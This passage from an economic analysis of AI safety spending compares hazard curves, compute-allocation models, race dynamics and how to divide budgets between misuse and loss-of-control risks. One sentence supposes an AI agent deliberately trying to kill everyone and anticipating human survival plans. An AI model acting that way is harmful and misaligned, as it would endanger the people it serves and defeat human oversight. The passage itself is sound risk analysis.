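The factor is 0.36 when safety research has a 5 percent share, 0.29 at 10 percent and 0.21 at 20 percent. It would be 0.60 if the lab did no safety research and 0.06 if it did only safety research.

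This curve falls between the exponential and the power law. After a year, the elasticity of the hazard with respect to the safety share is 0.26 at a share of 5 percent, close to the constant 0.3 in Aschenbrenner's first simulation. When the share quadruples, this elasticity doubles, whereas it would quadruple on an exponential curve and stay constant under a power law. The marginal return on safety compute is infinite at zero, because the square root is infinitely steep there, and each further unit removes a smaller fraction of the remaining hazard.

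On this curve, doubling the months of research doubles S, while doubling the safety share of compute from 5 to 10 percent raises S by only about a fifth.

The split between learning with and without dedicated compute is an assumption. The table shows the percentage of the hazard that remains after a year if none, half or nine-tenths of the learning at the 5 percent share would happen without dedicated compute.

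| Safety share (%) | None | Half (Gan's baseline) | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59.6 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 28.7 | 34.1 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 28.5 |

The calibration concerns learning at the 5 percent share, so all three curves fit it equally well. But raising the share from 5 to 20 percent removes almost two-thirds of the remaining hazard on the first curve and only a tenth on the last.

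### Where the numbers come from

The scenario bases its value of σ on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed and at about 40 percent under a *safety-case regime*, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

To get σ, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, the lab keeps its 5 percent safety share and total compute stops growing. The lab then follows the full-speed path with an extra year of safety knowledge. The 75 percent risk on the full-speed path is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the 40 percent risk under the safety-case regime is a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the extra knowledge has to reduce 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.356. This takes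 0.086 units of knowledge a month for 12 months.

The result depends heavily on this interpretation. A real safety-case regime might also move compute into safety. If the lab used its idle research compute for safety during the pause, the safety share would rise to 55 percent and the lab would learn 2.16 times as fast. The same two judgments would then imply a σ of only 0.040, and a year at the usual 5 percent share would leave 62 percent of the hazard instead of 36 percent.

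These results also depend on the judgment that the risk after the pause would be 40 percent. If the risk were 30 percent, σ would be 0.117 and a year at the usual share would leave about 25 percent of the hazard. If the risk were 50 percent, σ would be 0.060 and about 49 percent of the hazard would remain.

Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If research uses between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's total compute, safety gets 3 to 4.5 percent of the total, less than the 5 percent in the scenario.

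Public proposals and pledges are much higher. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. As an example of a legal minimum, the AI Futures Project suggests 25 percent for published safety research. On Gan's baseline curve, a year at 25 percent would leave 19 percent of the hazard.

### What a safety budget buys

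In the paper on allocating compute, the regulator limits how much customers may lose. The main limit is 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. That value rises with the square root of the compute they get, adjusted for model quality and discounted over time.

If the lab takes the extra safety compute from customers at a constant rate, this budget allows a safety share of 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Shifting the same sacrifice toward the start of the period lowers it to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the front-loaded policy lowers it to 14 percent. Front-loading cuts the cumulative hazard by nearly half at either level of full-speed risk.

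The front-loaded policy starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its final level, around month 15. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months, but research begun then has little time to build up knowledge, while knowledge gained early protects against all later hazard. Early safety work also hurts customers less, because the lab has less compute to offer them and its models are weaker.

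The advantage of starting early depends partly on the form of the learning equation. A 5 percent share provides eight times as much compute at month 18 as at the start but adds the same amount of knowledge. If compute-based learning instead grew with the square root of the amount of compute used, compute growth would no longer favor early safety work.

The next table gives the probability of catastrophe for larger budgets, starting from 75 percent. In the last column, the lab may also take compute from capability research. The lower figure in each range applies if customers cannot use any of the compute freed when development ends, and the higher figure applies if they can use all of it.

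| Budget (% of services) | Constant safety share (%) | Risk with that share (%) | Risk with front-loading (%) | Risk if research may also be cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 14.8 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 50.1–51.0 |
| 34.5 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 36.0 | 28.2–33.9 |
| 69.1 | 45.7 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 14.5–21.1 |

If customers are the only source of compute for safety, diverting the first 11.5 percent of services lowers risk by 24 points, and diverting the next 23 percent lowers it by 15. Doubling the budget again lowers it by only six. Cutting capability research helps more at large budgets, when little customer compute is left to divert.

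At the allocation under the main budget, moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving a unit from customers, because slower development gives knowledge more time to grow. But it also delays better models and the release of research compute to customers. Gan finds that research is the better source if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of compute once development is finished, and that customers are the better source if they would get more.

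This threshold depends on the formula for the value of services. If value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, taking safety compute from research loses less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can eventually use. If value is proportional to compute, taking it from customers loses less, even if their share stays at 45 percent. The current division of compute also matters, because taking compute from research delays it less when research already has a large share. If that share is above about 64 percent, taking compute from research always loses less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal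 use, so the research share could be below the 64 percent threshold.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Some proposals for regulating AI would cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe. Governments also worry that a long delay would let a rival country catch up. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late.

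Without any safety knowledge (S = 0), the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs an S of at least ln 57, or 4.05. Even if all its compute goes to safety research, S rises by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as in the calibration, no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

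This calculation leaves no compute for development, so meeting both limits in practice requires higher productivity. In Gan's solution, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, the lab can match its original research effort with 12.5 percent of its compute and put the rest into safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the calibrated value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

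At a productivity of 0.69, this plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the calibrated value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning also leaves a risk of about 8 percent, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

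Both thresholds are the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk. Staying under the original ceiling would be much easier if the full-speed risk were lower.

A ceiling can raise total risk if safety research is weak. In one simulation, the lab slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling and moves the freed research compute to safety. When safety research is a quarter as productive as in the calibration, with the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, the lab falls 52 months behind. The probability of catastrophe rises to 95 percent because a moderate hazard lasts for years.

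If safety research achieves nothing, a permanent cut in the research share also raises risk, but a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to their state hazard. This result depends on the step hazard being proportional to speed. If the hazard rose more than proportionally, catching up after the pause could add risk.

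### When knowledge goes out of date

In the baseline, a discovery about today's models protects equally well against later ones. Gan also considers knowledge that loses value as capability rises:

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)] − d × (dF/dt) × S.

With d = ln 2, half of a lab's initial knowledge is still useful at the end. The next table, from the paper on allocating compute, shows the effect of this and other changes. It compares full speed with a policy that raises the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers. The functions h and k stay fixed.

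| Version of the model | Risk at full speed (%) | Risk with more safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| Safety research half as productive | 93.5 | 88.4 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Half of early knowledge becomes useless | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Learning also grows with total compute | 59.2 | 35.2 |

In another version, the state hazard continues after the takeoff period, starting at its final level and declining only as knowledge grows. This puts the risk above 99 percent with or without the extra safety work. Gan's baseline therefore depends on the danger ending once AI reaches the final level, perhaps because such an AI, if still under control, could help make its successors safe.

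The loss of knowledge also makes it harder to say what a regulator can promise, because it widens the range between the productivity that any policy needs and the productivity at which learning first works from 0.57–0.69 to 0.49–1.07. The upper end rises because much of the first year's learning is obsolete by the time the strongest models arrive. The lower end falls because Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in this comparison, and when knowledge gives less protection, the models themselves must be less dangerous to produce the same risk.

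A lab can also do better by waiting before it pauses. In the baseline, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, if the lab moves its research compute into safety. The pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of early knowledge becomes useless and safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is about month 9, which reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Neither change alone makes waiting noticeably better.

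### Safety shares in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same equations to three competing labs. Each lab gains from finishing early but counts only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they chose one research share together to maximize their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months with a 4.1 percent risk.

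Requiring every racing lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. The difference between this result and that of a slower takeoff comes largely from the learning equation. Eighteen months at a 25 percent share produce 2.5 units of safety knowledge, while 69 months at 5 percent produce 5.9. The comparison assumes that safety researchers keep learning at the same rate for almost six years. It also requires an extreme slowdown, because if compute doubles every six months, a 69-month takeoff means putting only about 0.06 percent of compute into capability research.

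*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets the chance of failure at e^(−λτ), where τ is research time and λ is the learning rate, not the hazard. This has the same form as Gan's safety factor, e^(−S), when knowledge grows steadily. At a learning rate of 0.086 a month, a year of research leaves a 36 percent chance of failure. But this is a one-time risk that is 100 percent without research, whereas Gan's factor scales down a hazard of any size.

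The two models also differ in how danger affects the race. In *Strategic Preemption*, a catastrophe harms both competitors equally, whoever causes it. Its size therefore cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting, and a larger possible catastrophe does not slow them down. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up increases the hazard it faces itself, so it has some reason to hold back.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a simpler choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). As Gan describes it, companies or a planner decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Because the companies choose only once, we can use the model to compare different shares of resources for safety, but not to compare early safety work with late safety work.

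## One budget, several routes to catastrophe

Jones names two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, misuse by malicious people and the actions of a superintelligent system, but his model combines them in one hazard curve. In practice, a safety budget funds different work on each. Stopping terrorists from using AI to design a virus may do little to keep a powerful AI system under human control. A planner can instead treat each route as a *channel* with its own hazard curve.

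If any one channel is enough to cause the catastrophe, people survive only by escaping all of them. With independent cumulative hazards H₁ and H₂, the chance of survival is e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂), or e^(−(H₁+H₂)). A planner with a fixed budget therefore maximizes the chance of survival by minimizing H₁ + H₂.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Moving a dollar between channels lowers the total hazard whenever the dollar buys more safety in its new place. At the best split, the last dollar therefore has the same marginal return in every funded channel:

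−H₁′(x₁) = −H₂′(x₂).

A channel gets no money if even its first dollar would buy less than this. When risks are small, the same rule applies to expected losses, because they are nearly proportional to hazards.

Suppose the expected loss without safety spending is 8 percent of GDP from loss of control and 2 percent from misuse. Both losses fall exponentially, by a factor of e for each 1 percent of GDP spent on that channel. If x₁ is spending on loss of control and x₂ is spending on misuse, the marginal returns are 8e^(−x₁) and 2e^(−x₂), which are equal when x₁ exceeds x₂ by ln 4, or about 1.39. A budget of 1 percent of GDP goes entirely to loss of control, because the remaining loss there, 2.9 percent, is still above 2 percent. A budget of 2 percent splits into 1.69 and 0.31, which leaves a loss of 1.47 percent in each channel. The planner divides any further money equally.

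If risk follows a power law with an exponent of 1, the expected losses are 8/x₁ from loss of control and 2/x₂ from misuse. Here 8 and 2 are the losses after one unit of spending on each risk, because this curve is infinite at zero. Marginal returns are equal when 8/x₁² = 2/x₂², so loss of control gets twice as much spending as misuse at any budget. With an exponent of 0.3, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation, it gets 2.9 times as much.

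The table gives the amount that goes to the larger channel. The shifted power law, 8/(1+x₁) and 2/(1+x₂), is the curve that results from averaging over the beliefs of a planner who is very unsure how effective spending is. The logistic curves have their midpoints at 5.

| Total budget | Exponential | Power law | Shifted power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
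| 10 | 5.69 | 6.67 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 10.69 | 13.33 | 13.67 | 10.70 |

On the logistic curves, where early dollars achieve little, the planner puts the whole budget into one channel before funding the next. Loss of control, the larger channel, gets everything until the total reaches about 11.4. Beyond that, the planner moves some money from loss of control to misuse, because the last few units there were removing almost no risk. At a total of 12.5, loss of control gets only 7.6 and misuse gets 4.9. The larger channel does not always come first. If its midpoint were at 15, a planner with a budget of 8 would do better to fund the smaller one first.

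Effectiveness can also differ between channels. If risk falls exponentially with spending in both channels, but at twice the rate per dollar for misuse as for loss of control, misuse needs half as much money for the same proportional cut. Once both channels have funding, two-thirds of any additional money therefore goes to loss of control.

Combining the channels, as Jones does, changes the shape of the curve. In the exponential example, the total remaining loss at a budget B is 8e^(−B) + 2 while only the larger channel has funding, and 8e^(−B/2) after that. At small budgets, the loss from the unfunded channel is indistinguishable from a floor, so an analyst who fitted Jones's curve to those budgets would wrongly conclude that a fifth of the danger was impossible to remove.

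### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

If the planner can also choose the total budget, and every dollar of consumption has the same value, the planner spends on each channel what it would spend if that channel were the only risk, which is 2.08 for loss of control and 0.69 for misuse. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that the budgets can't be set separately like this when safety takes a large share of consumption.

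In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up a fixed share of consumption now and at that date. With the same curvature of utility as in Jones's model, it would give up at most 40 percent to avert one catastrophe and 60 percent to avert both. If the actual cost is 35 percent for each, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so the best choice is to avert only one. Once society has paid for the first project, consumption is scarcer, and averting the second catastrophe is worth only 33 percent of what remains.

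Martin and Pindyck summarize their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let Bᵢ be the proportional gain in utility from averting catastrophe i, and Kᵢ the proportional loss of utility from paying for it. The best set of projects maximizes

(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

Funding the best single project and then looking for the next best can therefore select the wrong set of projects. In another of their examples, averting catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Averting either B or C alone costs a fifth of consumption and is worth three-eighths.

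| Catastrophes averted | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B | 1.28 |
| A | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A is the best choice for a society that can avert only one catastrophe, but it does not belong in the best set.

These costs are far above any AI safety budget under discussion, and the interdependence nearly disappears when total spending is a few percent of consumption. But many small projects can together cost enough for the interdependence to matter. If each catastrophe costs 1.5 percent of consumption to avert and averting it is worth 2 percent, society should avert only 17 of them, even if there are many more.

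Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to rough estimates for seven dangers. With a utility curvature of 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a curvature of 4, which gives more weight to very severe losses, society should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Martin and Pindyck describe the figures as speculative and largely illustrative.

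The shape of the curve also affects whether the planner removes hazards completely or partially. When the planner can remove any fraction of a hazard, Martin and Pindyck assume in their benchmark that removing it in two steps costs the same as removing it in one. If complete removal takes 20 percent of consumption, the first half of the hazard takes 10.6 percent and the second half 9.4 percent, so returns rise slightly until the hazard is gone. The planner then normally reduces at most one hazard partially, and either eliminates each of the others or leaves it alone. If the first reductions are instead almost free and the last ones prohibitively expensive, the planner partially reduces every hazard.

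### Extinction reverses the effect of other dangers

In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes leave survivors poorer. If the curvature of utility is above 1, a second danger therefore makes it more valuable to avert the first, because people will need the consumption more. In the two-catastrophe example, society would give up 33 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat, and 40 percent if the other threatened too.

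When the catastrophe is extinction, a second danger makes averting the first less valuable. Suppose misuse and loss of control each have an independent 50 percent chance of ending civilization. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent. If it were the only danger, removing it would raise the chance from 50 to 100 percent. Removing both adds 75 percentage points, more than the 50 points found by adding the gains from removing only misuse and removing only loss of control.

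Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the share of consumption people would give up to avoid a proportional cut in consumption does not depend on how rich they are. In their own model, where the danger is extinction, the share people would give up to avoid it grows with wealth.

Health economists have studied the same interaction between causes of death. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue that because a person can die only once, protecting them from one disease gives them more reason to guard against others. A vaccination program should therefore save more lives than its direct effect suggests, and they report evidence of such spillovers from a United Nations immunization program. But this argument concerns the value of prevention, and a limited budget has the opposite effect. Chang analyzed health investment under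 competing risks and found that investments against different causes become substitutes under some conditions.

A floor on the risk in one channel shifts money to the others, because spending can reduce only the removable part of the risk. If spending cannot remove half of the expected loss from loss of control, the best allocation to that channel falls from 1.69 to 1.35 out of a budget of 2, and the allocation to the other channel rises from 0.31 to 0.65. The floor also lowers the value of everything the budget saves, because the people protected may still die from the unremovable risk. An unremovable 50 percent chance of catastrophe halves the benefit of every dollar spent on an independent channel, while a 1 percent chance reduces it by only 1 percent. Jones suggests including other existential risks in the discount factor β and expects them to change the results little if they are small.

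Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this effect weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. In their model, people who care about their descendants can offset the risk of their own deaths by having children, but nothing offsets the risk that everyone dies. With a constant population and no other reason for impatience, the discount rate equals the extinction hazard. A higher hazard therefore lowers the value of the future, as a permanent floor does.

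They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the extinction risk itself, which is the purpose of most safety spending. If future well-being is also discounted at 2 percent a year, permanently halving a hazard of 0.1 percent a year is worth about 1.2 years of well-being, while halving a hazard of 1 percent is worth 6.7 years. Greater danger weakens the case for spending mainly when it comes from a source that the spending does not affect.

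### Layers that must all fail

Channels are alternative routes to the same disaster. Defenses can also stand one behind another along a single route, like the redundant safeguards described earlier. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three such layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

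p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. (The letter e is a probability here, not the base of the exponential.)

Suppose the three probabilities are 20, 50 and 10 percent, so that p is 1 percent. Halving any one of them halves p, but a cut of ten percentage points halves p in the first layer, lowers it by a fifth in the second and reduces it to zero in the third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability a given sum could halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

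If every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they recommend spreading a large enough budget across all three, because returns diminish within each layer. They leave specific functional forms to later research, but the forms used for hazards show that ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to justify spreading the budget. The probabilities that the risk gets past each layer multiply, so the planner should equalize the *proportional* fall in each one from another dollar. On an exponential curve, this proportional fall never changes, so all the money should go to the layer where spending is most effective, however large the budget is.

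| Curve | Channels that add | Layers that multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Larger remaining loss first, then several channels | Only the layer with the most effective spending |
| Exponential with floor | Money moves toward channels with more removable risk | Most effective layer first, then others as it nears its floor |
| Power law in spending | Shares depend on the size of each risk and its exponent | Shares proportional to the exponents |
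| Logistic | Often one channel at a time | Only one layer |

With power laws, the initial size of each probability does not affect how the budget is split between layers. If the exponents are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the layers get a quarter, a quarter and half of the budget. The logistic curve differs most from this pattern. With two layers whose midpoints are both 5, spending a budget of 10 on one layer leaves 0.7 percent of the risk, while dividing it equally leaves about 25 percent.

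Uncertainty gives a better reason to spread the money. Suppose each of three layers follows an exponential curve, but the planner is very unsure how effective spending is in each layer, and these uncertainties are independent. Suppose also that spending x on a layer leaves an average share of 1/(1+x) of its failures. Spending a budget of 10 on one layer then leaves 9.1 percent of the risk on average. Splitting it equally among the three leaves 1.2 percent, because spending is unlikely to be ineffective in every layer. This advantage shrinks if the layers share weaknesses, as in the earlier example of safeguards that fail together.

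*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the idea of layers to AI, grouping technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A planner still has to match layers to channels. In the classification by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, an engineered virus spreads from person to person, so isolated shelters could save some people. An AI agent that deliberately tries to kill everyone could anticipate plans for survival, which makes resilience a weaker defense against loss of control.

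### Spending that affects several channels

Some measures lower several hazards at once, as safety knowledge does in Gan's compute-allocation model. For each such measure, the planner should add its marginal returns across all the hazards it affects and compare the total with the marginal return on the best specialized measure.

In the exponential example with losses of 8 and 2, suppose a shared measure, such as better security at AI companies, reduces both risks but is 90 percent as effective in each channel as specialized spending. Its first unit has a marginal return of 0.9 × (8 + 2) = 9, compared with 8 for specialized work on loss of control, so the whole budget should go to the shared measure. If the shared measure is 70 percent as effective, its initial return is 7. The planner then spends the first 0.54 units on specialized work on loss of control, which lowers the loss there to 4.67,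 and spends the rest on the shared measure. Below 50 percent, the shared measure is never worth buying, because specialized spending on both channels achieves the same result for less.

When one policy affects several dangers, Martin and Pindyck treat those dangers as a single catastrophe with a combined arrival rate. With a utility curvature of 4, they estimate that averting bioterrorism separately is not worth the cost of 3 percent of consumption. If the policy that averts nuclear terrorism also averted bioterrorism, society would get that protection at no extra cost.

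Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend the point to conditions that weaken many defenses, such as poor global governance. A regional war might pose no direct threat of extinction but still make countries less able to cooperate against other dangers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might have conflicting effects, slowing research on a treatment but also making it harder for terrorists to act.

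Efforts to reduce the two main AI risks, misalignment and misuse, may conflict in this way. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user. They also argue that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and that robustness, AI control methods and especially good governance seem essential for reducing misuse.

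Suppose each unit of spending on alignment still cuts the danger from loss of control by a factor of e, but also raises the danger from misuse by a factor of e^0.3, or about 35 percent. With no spending on misuse, alignment spending beyond about 2 percent of GDP would increase the total danger. The best split of a budget of 2 becomes 1.36 for alignment and 0.64 for misuse, which is twice what misuse would get without the side effect. The argument gives only the direction of the effect, so the 0.3 is illustrative.

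### How governments and funders divide the work

Public bodies already have to spread limited resources over several kinds of risk, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper finds loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible on the evidence it reviews, but supports further research because better measurement makes both overreaction and inaction less likely. It also recommends analyzing misuse and loss of control separately. The allocation rule requires separate estimates, because a single estimate for "AI risk" cannot show where the next dollar would achieve more.

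Private funders specialize too. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a Swiss nonprofit that focuses its AI safety work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The nonprofit plans to donate up to $100 million this year across all its causes. Another funder's AI resilience team covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

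The rule of equal marginal returns applies to everyone's combined spending, so individual funders can still specialize. A small funder does best by giving all its money to the channel where the next dollar buys the most safety, given what others already spend. In the exponential example, if others have spent 2 percent of GDP on preventing loss of control and nothing on preventing misuse, the next dollar avoids $1.08 of loss if spent on loss of control and $2 if spent on misuse.

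## Budgets under different curves with the same local elasticity

The models in the earlier sections use different data as well as different curves, so comparing their budgets does not isolate the effect of the curve. Suppose instead that several planners agree on today's spending, today's risk and the effect of the next dollar, and disagree only about how returns change as the budget grows.

### Five curves through the same point

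Suppose society now spends x₀ = 0.1 percent of GDP a year on safety and faces a remaining one-time risk of 1 percent over ten years. Jones puts the discounted value of life at 120 years of consumption, so the expected loss is 1.2 years of GDP, or L = 12 percent of GDP for each of the ten years. The elasticity of risk, η, is 0.1, so 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.1 percent. For now, every dollar of consumption has the same value.

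The loss avoided by one more dollar is then

R = ηL/x₀ = 0.1 × 12/0.1 = 12.

The next dollar avoids $12 of expected loss whichever curve is right. The planner should keep spending until the next dollar avoids only $1 of expected loss, and the curves differ in how much spending that takes.

On a power law, the return falls in proportion to (x/x₀)^(−(1+η)). Setting R(x/x₀)^(−(1+η)) equal to 1 gives the best budget x*:

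x*/x₀ = R^(1/(1+η)).

On an exponential curve with the same elasticity today, the return falls in proportion to e^(−η(x−x₀)/x₀), so

x*/x₀ = 1 + ln(R)/η.

If spending can remove only a share φ of the current risk, that share has to fall 1/φ times as fast to produce the same elasticity today. The budget is then

x*/x₀ = 1 + φ ln(R)/η.

The other two curves each need one more assumption. The logistic curve starts with risk at 90 percent of its maximum, so returns to spending are still rising. The backstop-shaped curve uses the DICE abatement equation, with its exponent of 2.6, for risk instead of emissions. On that curve, present spending has eliminated 21 percent of the original risk, and eliminating all of it would cost 6.1 percent of GDP.

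| Curve | Best budget (% of GDP) | Current risk left (%) | Spending plus remaining loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.96 | 80 | 10.5 |
| Exponential | 2.6 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Exponential, half removable | 1.3 | 54 | 7.8 |
| Logistic | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Backstop-shaped | 5.7 | 3 | 6.0 |

At the present budget, spending plus expected loss comes to 12.1 percent of GDP, so a planner would gain by spending more under any of the curves. The best budget ranges from eight to 57 times today's spending, depending on the curve. The power law and the logistic curve give the two smallest budgets, which are close together for opposite reasons. Under the power law, further spending reduces risk too little to be worthwhile, while under the logistic curve, spending 0.81 percent of GDP already removes nearly all the risk.

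A second observation close to today's budget would do little to distinguish the five curves. If society doubled its spending to 0.2 percent of GDP, 85 to 93 percent of the current risk would remain, depending on the curve. Without the logistic curve, the range narrows to 90 to 93 percent.

### Why the order reverses

If the elasticity today is 1 instead of 0.1, the next dollar avoids $120 of loss and the ranking changes.

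| Curve | Best budget if η = 0.1 (% of GDP) | Best budget if η = 1 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Exponential | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Exponential, half removable | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| Logistic | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Backstop-shaped | 5.7 | 0.23 |

The power law now has the largest budget, and the other four budgets have shrunk even though each early dollar achieves ten times as much.

The order reverses because the elasticity stays constant on the power law but rises with spending on the exponential curve. If the elasticity is 0.1 today, halving the risk on the power law takes about a thousand times today's budget. On the exponential curve, each halving costs 0.69 percent of GDP, which is more than today's spending but far less than the expected loss.

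When the elasticity is 1, halving the risk on the exponential curve costs 0.07 percent of GDP each time, so there is soon little risk left to remove. On the power law, 9 percent of the risk remains when spending reaches 1.1 percent of GDP. The two curves give the same budget, about 1.5 percent of GDP, when the elasticity is about 0.24.

The definition of safety spending can also change which curve gives the larger budget. Suppose that, on a narrower definition, society spends only 0.01 percent of GDP, and the elasticity is still 0.1. The exponential budget falls from 2.6 to 0.49 percent of GDP, because a tenth as much money now has the same proportional effect. The power-law budget falls only from 0.96 to 0.78 percent. This matters in practice because estimates of current safety spending depend heavily on the definition.

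Declining marginal utility lowers larger budgets more. If marginal utility is c^(−2), as in Jones's model, the budget under the backstop curve in the original example falls from 5.7 to 4.8 percent of GDP. The budget falls from 2.6 to 2.5 percent under the exponential curve and from 0.96 to 0.94 percent under the power law, so the order of the three stays the same.

### How far apart the published estimates are

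Published calibrations differ widely even on the effect of the next dollar, which the example assumes everyone agrees on. The table compares them by the share of total risk that spending 1 percent of GDP a year would remove over ten years. (Consumption and GDP are the same in Jones's model before any safety spending.) The last column gives the loss that the first dollar avoids if the one-time risk is 1 percent.

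| Calibration | Risk removed by 1% of GDP (%) | Loss avoided by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, β = 2 | 2 | $0.24 |
| Jones's baseline | 3 | $0.42 |
| Top of Jones's range, ξ = 0.99 and φ = 1 | 37 | $5.50 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's estimate, β = 86.7 | 58 | $10.40 |

At the first dollar, the slope implied by β = 86.7 is 25 times as steep as in Jones's baseline. Even his most favorable values give a shallower slope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use both the highest and the lowest slope in the table. The matched example, in which the next dollar avoids $12, is close to their high estimate and far from Jones's baseline.

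The high estimate uses a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, treat as a lower bound. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would raise β to about 490. Spending 1 percent of consumption would then remove more than 99 percent of the risk.

However, we can learn little about AI from Shulman and Thornley's figure. They add up the costs of the measures they recommend and get about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. At most $10 billion of the total is for AI safety and governance. About 94 percent is for biological threats, including $122 billion for a network that would monitor water for new pathogens. Yet AI is the largest source of danger in their calculation, at 10 percent over a century, compared with 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics.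 The spending could therefore be well worth the money for its effect on pandemics, and we would still know almost nothing about the return on AI safety research.

Their 1.85 percent is also the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, which humanity might survive. To support the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, they imagine many possible worlds consistent with the evidence and judge that the measures would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar" and say that a full defense would need more detail than their chapter allows.

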